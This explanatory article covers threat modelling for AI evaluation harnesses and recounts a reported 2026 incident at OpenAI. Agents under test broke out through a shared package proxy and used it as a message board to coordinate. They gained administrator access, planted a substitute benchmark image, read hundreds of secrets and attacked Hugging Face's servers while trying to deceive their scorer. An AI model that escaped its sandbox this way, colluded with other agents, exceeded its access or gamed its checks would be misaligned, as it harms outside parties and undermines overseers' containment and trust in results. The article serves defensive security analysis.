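# Threat modelling AI evaluation harnesses and internal tooling

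## What an evaluation harness contains and what threat modelling asks

An evaluation harness is the software that gives an AI model its tasks, runs its actions, scores the results and stores the logs. AI laboratories, government institutes and specialist companies use harnesses to find out what a model can do before its release, including whether it can write working software or break into a computer. These tests need a machine on which the model can run commands, so the harness executes code that nobody has inspected next to accounts and keys that belong to the organisation running the test.

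Threat modelling means setting out what a system has to protect, from whom, how an attack could happen, and which defences are in place. Security engineers have long applied it to products that customers use. Its use for evaluation harnesses and other internal tooling (software a laboratory uses for its own research and operations and does not sell) drew much more attention after July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

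### Two senses of "harness"

The word "harness" has two meanings, and writers on AI security often use it without specifying which. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both. An evaluation harness runs tests end to end. It supplies instructions and tools, runs many tasks at once, records every step, grades the outputs and adds up the results. An agent harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It passes inputs to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code is one example. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* draws the same distinction.

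An evaluation harness often runs an agent harness inside it. Inspect is an open-source evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's guide, Inspect can run Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI as the agent under test.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested three agent harnesses with six models by hiding hostile instructions in files and messages that the agent had to process. The attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of attempts, depending on the combination of model and harness. But the study assumes that the attacker cannot control the benchmark's own runtime, its scoring criteria or the underlying infrastructure. Those are parts of the evaluation harness, so the percentages don't show how well an evaluation harness would withstand an attack.

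### One run, from task file to log

This section uses the example of a small capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the participant must break into a designated machine and retrieve a hidden string. The example harness is Inspect, chosen because UK AISI documents it publicly and in detail. Other harnesses differ in their specifics.

The run starts with a task file, a short program containing the question for the model, the expected answer, the data files to copy in, the tools the model may use and the scoring rule. The harness executes this file in its own main process, with the permissions of whoever started the test and usually with access to that person's keys. Running a downloaded benchmark therefore requires about as much trust in its author as running any other program. If the benchmark fetches data over the network, the user must also trust whoever controls that data.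 A security-audit checklist for UK AISI's public collection of benchmarks, which SkillsMP has reposted, gives a "high" rating to remote data files in formats that can execute code when loaded.

The next component is the container image, a packaged file system from which the harness starts an isolated environment called a container. Our exercise needs two images, one for the model's working environment and one for the "victim" machine that holds the string. If the task's author specifies no image, Inspect takes a standard Python image from a public registry, using a label that the publisher can later attach to different contents. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual page on isolation, advises users who want to control this to pin the image to a digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents. They then have to update the digest by hand to receive security fixes. The trusted party is the image's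 publisher, and using a private registry adds a login credential.

A scheduler decides how many runs start at once and on which machines. With Docker, a widely used container system, Inspect's default limit is twice the number of available processors. On a larger cluster, many sandboxes share one machine, according to the manual for Hawk, the evaluation system built by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Ordinary containers also share that machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. The scheduler needs permission to create containers, which is a powerful credential on a shared cluster. Everyone with work on the cluster relies on the scheduler to keep runs apart.

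The sandbox is the isolated environment in which the model's commands run. Nothing inside it should be trusted, and ideally it holds no credentials. Inspect disables network access when it generates the Docker configuration itself. If the evaluation's author supplies a configuration file, that file replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker gives containers outbound internet access by default. An author who writes a file only to raise a memory limit therefore also opens the network, unless the file includes the line that disables it. UK AISI warns users not to rely on restricted user accounts inside the container, since a capable model may gain full administrative rights there.

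The model itself runs elsewhere. The harness sends the conversation so far to a network address, called the model endpoint, and receives the next action from it. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, an August 2025 post by UK AISI, describes how Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. This keeps the endpoint's key away from the model's code, but the most privileged process in the system continually receives text from an untrusted model. UK AISI said there that sandboxed agents might one day use injection attacks to reach that process. Switching off the container's network does not restrict the harness process, which needs the internet to reach the model. When the sandboxes run at a commercial cloud provider, as with Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, the harness process can run on a researcher's own computer, alongside credentials for the provider.

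A model may need a scanning tool that its sandbox image lacks. Opening the internet to the sandbox would defeat the isolation, so a laboratory may run a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and stores software packages for the sandboxes. OpenAI gave its sandboxes access to such a service, and according to its technical report on the July 2026 incident, many research workloads used the same credential for it. The proxy must accept requests from untrusted code and be able to fetch from the internet, so the laboratory is trusting it to pass only packages.

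When the model submits an answer or reaches its limit, the scorer determines whether it solved the task. In our exercise, the scorer can simply check that the answer contains the hidden string. For a coding benchmark, it usually runs a set of tests on the model's program. The scorer holds the right answer, and if it uses a second model to judge the work, it also needs a key for that model. In Inspect, the scorer's code runs in the harness process, outside the container, and only the commands it sends to the sandbox run there. But it often has to read files that the model under test produced. Until October 2026, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), reading a file from a Docker sandbox involved unpacking an agent-controlled archive on the host machine.

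Finally, the harness writes a transcript of messages, commands, outputs and scores to a log store, often a cloud storage folder for which it holds a write credential. Researchers reopen these logs to recompute scores or recover interrupted tests. Before further changes that UK AISI lists for October 2026, reopening a log in these ways could make Inspect import program files named in the log. This weakness is code execution from untrusted data, and the boundary at risk is between the log store and the computer of whoever opens the log.

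### The four questions

The most common form of threat modelling, which the security engineer Adam Shostack popularised, consists of four questions. What are we building? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job?

Engineers usually answer the opening question with a data-flow diagram. It shows the people and outside systems, the running programs, the data stores, and an arrow for every movement of data between them. In our run, the outside parties are the researcher, the image publisher, the model provider and the public package registries. The programs are the harness process (with the scorer inside it), the scheduler, the sandbox and the package proxy. The stores are the task files, images and logs.

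The engineers then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parts that they trust to different degrees. AI Engineer's guide to AI security recommends recording where anything that crosses a boundary came from, who could have influenced it, which identity carries it, what checks it went through, and what becomes reachable on the other side. In a harness, the least trusted component, the sandbox, is in the middle of the diagram, whereas most of the untrusted parties in an ordinary web application are at the edge, sending requests in. Arrows run from the sandbox to the host machine, the package proxy and the harness process, and through the harness process to the scorer and the logs.

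To work out what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, and the team checks whether each kind applies to each part of the diagram.

| Category | Property at stake | Example in an evaluation harness | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | One run uses a credential that all runs share, and the package proxy takes it for another run | Sandbox to proxy |
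| Tampering | Integrity | Code in the sandbox uses a writable shared folder to change the settings of later runs | Sandbox to host |
| Repudiation | Accountability | An employee alters a stored log and can deny it, because no independent record exists | Staff to log store |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A tool prints a key into the transcript, where anyone with access to the logs can read it | Harness process to log store |
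| Denial of service | Availability | Files from one run fill the host's disk and stop the other runs | Sandbox to host |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Code in the sandbox takes over the shared kernel and gains control of everything on the machine | Sandbox to host |

Two of these examples correspond to changes that UK AISI made to Inspect in October 2026. The harness now blocks writable host folders in Docker sandboxes by default, and reading a file out of a sandbox can no longer fill the host's disk.

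STRIDE does not rank threats by importance, and the priorities for a harness are unusual because it produces measurements. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) distinguish two kinds of failure in *AI Sandboxes*. In a containment breach, harm gets out of the test environment. In what they call evidentiary corruption, the environment or its records change so that the results support a stronger claim than they should. The paper deals largely with robots and industrial systems, but the distinction applies equally to software benchmarks. If someone alters a score, the laboratory may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs, even though no data leaves and no service fails.

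To answer the third question, the team decides whether to remove the feature that creates each threat, add a control, pass the risk to another party, or accept it. UK AISI's guidance describes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits what the model may call, host isolation keeps it from taking over the underlying machine, and network isolation limits which other systems it can reach. Technical leads and what UK AISI calls senior responsible owners decide case by case how much of each an evaluation needs. Naming an owner helps because otherwise a team can accept a risk without anyone having decided to.

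Teams seem most likely to skip the last question. Singh and colleagues argue that anyone claiming containment needs a record showing that the relevant control was active during the run itself. For threat modelling, a configuration file that disables the network would be weaker evidence than a failed connection attempt from inside the container on the day of the run. The answers also go out of date. OpenAI's containers had controls to address unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of what a model did on the network, and OpenAI writes that these reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time".

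### How a system enters security review

Even a well-staffed security team cannot examine every program its company runs, so companies use rules to decide which systems go through security review, which examines a system's threat model and controls before or during its use. Practice varies, but three rules are common.

A launch gate is a point in the release process that a product cannot pass without the security team's approval. Data classification sorts a company's information into levels such as public, internal, confidential and restricted, and systems that hold more sensitive data must meet stricter requirements. Audit scope is the list of systems that an outside auditor examines. Companies set this scope themselves under SOC 2, an American framework for reporting on a service provider's controls, and ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. They generally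 limit it to the services their customers pay for.

Suppose three researchers write a small tool that reads benchmark tasks from a shared folder, starts a container for each, and puts the scores on an internal web page. They never launch it as a product, so no launch gate applies. The tasks are public and the model's answers contain no personal information, so the data gets a low classification. Customers do not depend on the tool, so it falls outside the audit, and no one has broken a rule at any stage.

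The same tool has a key to an unreleased model, permission to start containers on a shared cluster and write access to the folder where the laboratory keeps its results. It also runs code that a model wrote a few seconds earlier. All three rules miss it because they depend on some connection to customers, and none is based on what someone could reach by taking over the system. Other checks, such as penetration tests of the internal network or reviews of cloud accounts, can catch it only if the people doing them know about the tool or happen to come across it.

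Whether customer data was affected can also be a poor measure of how serious an incident was. OpenAI reports that the July 2026 activity did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. But its models had compromised internal research infrastructure and parts of another company's production systems, the live systems that company's users depend on.

### Three directions of harm

A threat model also has to specify who or what might cause the harm, and who might be harmed. For evaluation harnesses there are three cases, and they need different defences.

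Attackers of the harness might be strangers who find an exposed service, suppliers of a poisoned image or package, or employees who misuse legitimate access. They might target the model, the benchmark's secret answers, the credentials or the result. Evaluations by outside testers add accounts to protect. There is no standard approach to managing credentials for their access, and even low-level access can help an attacker map a system, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, a press account of a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Conventional security practice addresses most of these threats if someone applies it to the harness.

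The evaluated model can attack the harness from inside. The organisation gives this potential attacker a command line and often starts hundreds of copies of it. In a safeguards-off evaluation, it also removes the released product's classifiers and monitoring to measure the model's full capability. The model does not have to be malicious to cause harm. In August 2025, UK AISI described agents accidentally damaging infrastructure as its main current concern, and OpenAI attributes the behaviour of July 2026 to models trying to solve their assigned tasks. The motive makes less difference to the design of defences than one might expect, because a model pursuing a high score can exploit the same weakness as one trying to escape.

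A run can also harm third parties. Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Threat models usually list the assets of the organisation that writes them, so they would omit a third party's server. The server's owner cannot prepare for a test they do not know about, but the laboratory can limit the run's outbound access beforehand, for instance by allowing connections only to named hosts, an option that METR offers in Hawk.

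## OpenAI's 2026 evaluations and the package proxy they shared

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI trained and tested models in a research environment that gave each run its own container. Agents escaped through the package proxy, the internal server that supplied their software, and in July they attacked Hugging Face. Most of what outsiders know comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The other main source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

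### The environment and its proxy

The environment gave an agent a computer with a command line and Python and, for some tasks, a browser and the ability to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, and the rules varied by workload. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access. Others could read web pages through WebCache, a service that fetched internet content under central controls.

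Containers could not contact public package registries directly. They sent their requests to an internal installation of Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog. OpenAI expected this to reduce direct contact with the outside and make package installation more reliable. Many workloads shared the same proxy credential by design.

The main benchmark in the incident was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the model must exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the benchmark with safeguards off, without the standing instructions its products use or a second model to check risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's automated monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover these evaluations, although it covered many training runs and most internal coding work.

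The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at tasks and to work with other agents. The research model drove most of the activity. In July, OpenAI described it as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI wrote that it had never intended to release the model, which would mean that the model had no launch gate ahead of it.

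Blocking a container's own connections does not stop it from reaching the internet through the proxy, which was allowed to make outbound connections. Security engineers call this transitive access, meaning access gained through an intermediate service. The agents crossed the boundary between the sandbox and the internet this way by exploiting server-side request forgery, a class of weakness that lets someone make a server send requests of their choosing.

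On July 9, an agent gained root access (full administrative control) on the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the proxy.

The proxy also connected the runs to each other. Artifactory does not isolate one user's activity from another's, as METR points out, so agents could see packages that other agents had fetched. The shared credential made it harder to tell which run had made a request. Because the proxy also stored container images, an agent that controlled it could tamper with the software that later evaluations would run.

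### From a stray file to an administrator account

The earliest trace OpenAI has confirmed is a file that agents wrote to the proxy on April 20. On May 8, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to make the proxy fetch the files, leaving a file of its own on the proxy in the process.

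On May 12, another agent could not get a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on the proxy asking any agent that had the file to upload it. From the next day onwards, other agents found such notes and added more, and the proxy became a message board. The agents did not have to exploit a software vulnerability, because their shared credential let them write to the proxy. This excessive write permission let them cross the boundary between runs.

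By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the proxy, partly with the help of information on the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload reached it through WebCache. They found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a relay there for further web requests. The weakness was that the outbound control between the sandbox and the internet allowed write requests. This activity took place more than six weeks before the July attack, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected.

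Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have, but neither observation led to a wider response.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym took over the proxy. They exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens, a case of improper signature verification, to get valid administrator tokens as an ordinary user. This crossed the boundary between the proxy's users and its administrators. The agents created two administrator accounts and installed plugins, which are small programs that extend Artifactory. They could then run commands as the service itself.

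A security monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about a port sweep, an attempt to discover which services on a network accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the proxy as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. Scanning a network is normal for a model told to break into a computer, so the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. But the responders already knew that the agents had gone beyond their assigned targets, and this was the clearest opportunity to stop them before July.

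The agents kept their access for another week, until the volume of their activity made the proxy unavailable late on July 4. While dealing with the outage on July 5, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and the plugins, and realised that someone had taken administrator control. They took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went into service early on July 6 according to the technical report's timestamps, although OpenAI's summary lists the rebuild under July 8. Staff removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the token flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

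According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the communication between agents mattered. Their repairs were reasonable for a compromised server, but the rebuilt proxy could still reach the internet, and agents could still write to it.

### Back on the internet within a day

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, no more than about a day after the evaluations restarted. By that afternoon they also had a new message board, built from folder names. Removing the shared credential had not prevented this, because the minimal permissions agents needed to install packages also allowed them to create folders.

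The rebuild had wiped the old board but had not changed the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings or using tools in unintended ways. Serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply over one training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of turning the proxy into a message board more readily available to the model. Rebuilding a server does not remove what a model has learned from its earlier access, so incident responders cannot assume, as they usually do, that a rebuild removes whatever the attacker left behind.

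METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main new board between July 8 and July 13, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used exposed credentials and specially prepared datasets to execute code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

On July 13, the agents also took over the rebuilt proxy, this time by exploiting unsafe deserialisation, in which a program reconstructs objects from stored data without first checking that the data is safe. They crossed the boundary between the contents of a package and the proxy's own process. The agents obtained the key the proxy used to sign access tokens, so they could issue themselves administrator credentials.

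OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with the proxy prompted OpenAI to start its own investigation.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to the attack, and its records of the attack included OpenAI's proxy. This evidence connected the two investigations nine days after agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server.

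### Damage inside OpenAI

The agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems were separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. They began on July 9 with an attack on benchmark images. An agent exploited a path traversal flaw, which lets someone write data outside its intended location. The proxy fetched an image that agents had published on an outside service and stored it under the name of a trusted image for CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym. This put at risk the boundary between a single run and the image store that supplied later runs.

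The agent was trying to get the substituted image to run as the target it had to attack, which would let it execute commands there and complete its task. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the cache succeeded but found no evidence that any workload had pulled or run the image.

If a later evaluation had used that image, OpenAI would have tested models against a target that an agent had prepared. That would have added what Singh and colleagues call evidentiary corruption to the containment breach. Pinning images to a digest protects against this kind of substitution.

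The most serious access came on July 19, when agents used a Linux kernel vulnerability to break out of one of the proxy's containers and gain root access on the host machine. They became administrators of a cluster running Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. They also obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud secrets store, its cloud identity management system, and the continuous-integration platform that builds and tests code for the research environment.

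The agents used these credentials to read 956 secrets, including the proxy's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers with public addresses, which pass incoming traffic to the machines behind them. According to OpenAI, this potentially exposed a limited part of its internal research infrastructure to internet traffic.

A different internal model regained administrator access to the proxy on the same day. It belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release at the time. The model found the signing key that earlier agents had stolen, along with code for using it, in a part of the proxy's cache that required no login. OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft, so the key still worked. The weakness was a secret exposed in shared storage, and the boundary crossed was again the one between runs.

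In ExploitGym, an agent took over the network endpoints of its target machine, and other agents were connecting to those endpoints. Any score from those runs is therefore suspect, even if an agent found a legitimate solution.

Much of the damage on July 19 came after OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert at 12:03 UTC. Agents read the secrets at 14:43, gained root access on the host at 15:59 and created a new administrator account on the proxy at 16:48. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Because the attackers were OpenAI's own processes, a quick way to suspend all high-risk evaluations could have stopped them while staff traced the alert to its source. During the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

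This part of the story comes from OpenAI's own account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but METR and Redwood did not examine the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

### Unsolved tasks and the agents' aim

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and it allowed some of them far more than its products do.

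Time may explain part of this pattern. An agent that can't solve its task keeps exploring after a successful one would have stopped, so it has longer to find the board. The figures show which runs carried the most risk, but they don't show that impossible tasks have some special effect on a model's behaviour.

METR calls a task "impossible" if nobody could exploit the target software through the specified vulnerability, so a task that went unsolved may still have been possible. It found that most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers did not intend to include any, but they had warned that there might be some because it can be hard to tell whether a vulnerability is exploitable.

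The training tasks in May had a similar problem, since they depended on files the agents could not reach. A broken task usually makes scores harder to interpret. In this environment it was also a security risk, because it left a capable agent with a large computing budget and no legitimate way to finish.

METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the new board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. Early coverage assumed instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as trying to find solutions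 online.

They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that most of the agents already had the correct flag, and that the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

Good evidence supports the finding on motive. The investigators had the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. But they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR states that, apart from cases noted in the text, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions.

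The agents could already generate the answers, so protecting the answers better would not have removed their reason to attack. They wanted information about the scoring rule and tried to get it from an outside company that they thought might have it. A laboratory's threat model therefore has to treat the workings of its scorer as a target, along with any third party that could plausibly hold a copy.

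### How far OpenAI's explanation holds

OpenAI attributes the escape largely to zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker when first exploited. It attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

The claim about vulnerabilities fits most of the attacks on the proxy, but it does not cover the whole incident.

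| First use | Class of weakness | Boundary crossed | Known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Excessive write permission | Run to run | Yes, part of the design |
| June 26 | Improper signature verification | Proxy user to proxy administrator | No |
| July 8–9 | Server-side request forgery, after the rebuild | Sandbox to internet | No |
| July 9 | Path traversal | Run to shared image store | No |
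| July 13 | Unsafe deserialisation | Package contents to proxy process | No |
| July 19 | Linux kernel vulnerability | Container to host | Yes, already public |

The message board came from OpenAI's own configuration, and agents took over the host using a kernel vulnerability that had recently been made public, so neither involved a zero-day.

JFrog's security advisories partly support OpenAI's account of the proxy. OpenAI gives a public identifier for only one of the Artifactory flaws, the image-cache weakness CVE-2026-66384, which JFrog listed on August 12. Two advisories from July 27 match the token and deserialisation flaws, but only by description. Neither OpenAI's report nor JFrog's account of their collaboration gives the version of Artifactory that OpenAI was running, so outsiders cannot tell whether an update would have closed any of the routes earlier.

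The flaws that the agents found in Artifactory were new, but JFrog had already disclosed similar ones in the same product. In 2022, it disclosed a deserialisation flaw. In 2024, it disclosed one flaw that could give low-privileged users administrative access and another that could lead to cache poisoning, the planting of false content in a cache. Someone threat modelling the research environment could have assumed that the proxy might fail in these ways, and asked what an agent could reach if it did.

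More scrutiny of Artifactory also turned up many more flaws. JFrog lists 43 advisories for the product from July 27 to August 28, 2026, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026. Most of the new ones have no known link to OpenAI's incident. One of them, which could give administrative control to someone without an account, has since come under attack elsewhere, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

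OpenAI could not have told from standard severity scores which of these flaws mattered most. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) rates the image-cache weakness 5.3 out of 10, or medium. But stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists it in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The score describes the flaw in Artifactory generally, so it cannot reflect OpenAI's use of the same cache to supply benchmark targets to agents with a reason to replace them.

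JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) claims that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog sells the product, so it has an interest in emphasising the speed of the repairs. The claim may be accurate for the flaws that the companies knew about in early July, but agents found new ones on July 8, 9 and 13. Fast patching helps against an attacker who reuses a known flaw, but these agents could find another within days.

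Since September 5, Artifactory has blocked remote plugin installation by default, though an administrator can enable it, according to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*. JFrog describes the change as security hardening and does not mention OpenAI, but agents had used plugins to gain lasting control of the proxy in June.

OpenAI also writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox, but it doesn't describe the tests. The sandbox would probably have passed a test that tried to connect directly from the container to the internet, since the block on direct connections held on July 9 even against an agent with root access. To find the actual weakness, testers would have had to treat the proxy as part of the sandbox's boundary and try to get out through it.

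The argument that this was a rare confluence is less convincing. Impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between agents had all appeared during training in May. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to persist and collaborate, and ExploitGym's developers had warned about the impossible tasks. An event that is rare in a single run also becomes likely across tens of thousands of runs. Once one agent had started a message board on a shared server, the others only had to find it.

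OpenAI has a stronger case on precedent. It calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and staff reading an alert in June had no earlier incident to compare it with. The lack of precedent may explain why they did not foresee the scale of what followed, but it doesn't explain why evaluations resumed two days after responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the proxy.

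OpenAI concedes some of this. It writes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary published the same day that they "should have". A team at OpenAI had seen the message board in late May, and the responders to the June 27 alert had also identified it, but this information did not reach the people who led the July 5 response.

OpenAI also states that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitoring better at recognising this type of behaviour. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on June 27.

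Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the technical report contains no code and omits both the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents and the example messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. The summary does quote some messages and passages of reasoning, which partly addresses these gaps.

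The omission of the prompt matters more. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the tests used the agent harness and standing instructions from its products. If instructions have an effect that large, outsiders cannot judge how much of the incident came from the models and how much from OpenAI's test setup without knowing what the agents were told about the limits of their task. OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about the prompt.

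## Benchmark software that executes the files and answers it receives

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got into its production systems by uploading datasets. When the company's servers opened the files, the contents caused the servers to disclose secrets and run commands. Evaluation harnesses also open data files written by strangers, load models that come with their authors' own programs, and run the code that a tested model submits as its answer. Any of these inputs can be used to attack the program that processes it, and submitted code can also tamper with its own score.

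### How datasets gave agents access to Hugging Face

Hugging Face's website can preview the first rows of a dataset for people who have not downloaded it. Machines called dataset workers open the uploaded file to prepare the preview. The workers ran in the company's production environment and held credentials for it, so anyone who could publish a dataset could choose what a fairly privileged program would read.

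Publishing a dataset on Hugging Face requires an account. On July 10, according to OpenAI, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the agents' message board. The next day, an agent published a dataset that made a worker return files from its own disk, including production credentials. This weakness, arbitrary file disclosure, crossed the boundary between a dataset's contents and the worker reading them. The agent had not yet run any commands on the worker.

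Later on July 11, agents began running commands through template injection. A template is text with gaps for a program to fill in. Some template systems also evaluate expressions written in the gaps, so someone who controls the template can make the program carry out their instructions. An agent also exploited an out-of-bounds read, a flaw that makes a program return neighbouring parts of its memory. Both attacks crossed the same boundary as the file disclosure.

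By July 13, agents had run commands on 41 workers. They took less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrative and host-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters, using credentials they found along the way. They downloaded four private code repositories and modified a private source repository, although the change never reached a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and found its published software clean.

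The agents also copied private files belonging to CyberGym, the benchmark whose images they had tried to replace at OpenAI. One was a 16 MB archive, and another, from a user's account, was 731 MB. Researchers who keep test material in a private repository rely on the host's security to keep it secret from the models they want to test.

Hugging Face has described the entry routes in two ways. Its July 16 disclosure lists two paths to code execution, a loader that ran remote code and a template injection. Its technical timeline from late July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, places both routes in the same data loader and describes one of them as a read that returned local files (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The later version is probably right, since it matches OpenAI's account and draws on logs that Hugging Face recovered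 from the agents.

A ban on executing code from datasets would not have protected the credentials, because the worker leaked them while reading data. Keeping useful credentials off the workers would have made it much harder for the agents to get further by either route.

Hugging Face closed the code-execution paths, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also set stricter rules for what may run in its clusters. The attack had taken place over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

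Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs within its systems. An evaluation team that depends on another company's models could face the same refusals when it investigates an incident.

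### Programs inside dataset and model repositories

According to the later account, the agents did not need a dataset that contained a program, though Hugging Face used to accept those too. Its datasets library, which many harnesses use to fetch benchmarks, supported loading scripts, Python programs that an author stored with a dataset to download and arrange the data. Loading such a dataset ran the author's script with the user's permissions.

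Hugging Face also switched off website previews for datasets with loading scripts because some people were abusing them, as it explained in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. It recommended formats such as CSV and Parquet, which contain only data.

Version 4.0.0 of the library removed loading scripts, according to the release notes that NewReleases republishes. Some older benchmarks then stopped loading. A user who reported this in *Cannot load Conll2003* received two suggestions, to use a copy of the dataset without a script or to go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Using the copy keeps scripts disabled, whereas the older library can run scripts from any dataset, not just the one that failed. A team that freezes old software versions to keep its results comparable may therefore re-enable loading scripts without noticing.

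Model repositories can also contain programs. A model on Hugging Face consists mainly of weights (the numbers that training produced), and a standard library usually supplies the code to run them. An author with a new design can put that code in the repository instead. The library runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, and the code then has the same access as the user's own programs.

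Checkmarx, a security company, calls the option dangerous and criticises Apple for telling people to use it when they load Apple's models. The option requires users to opt in, but it doesn't show them what the code does or restrict the code once they agree.

Hugging Face refused to take this risk in its own evaluations. In *Why is "trust_remote_code" not supported?*, Q-bert asked why the company would not test a collection of models based on the Mamba architecture. The reply was that the company could not allow remote code on its evaluation cluster because the cluster had no sandbox at the time. This kept strangers' code off the cluster but left some unusual models untested. A sandbox containing no credentials would have let the company test them with much less risk.

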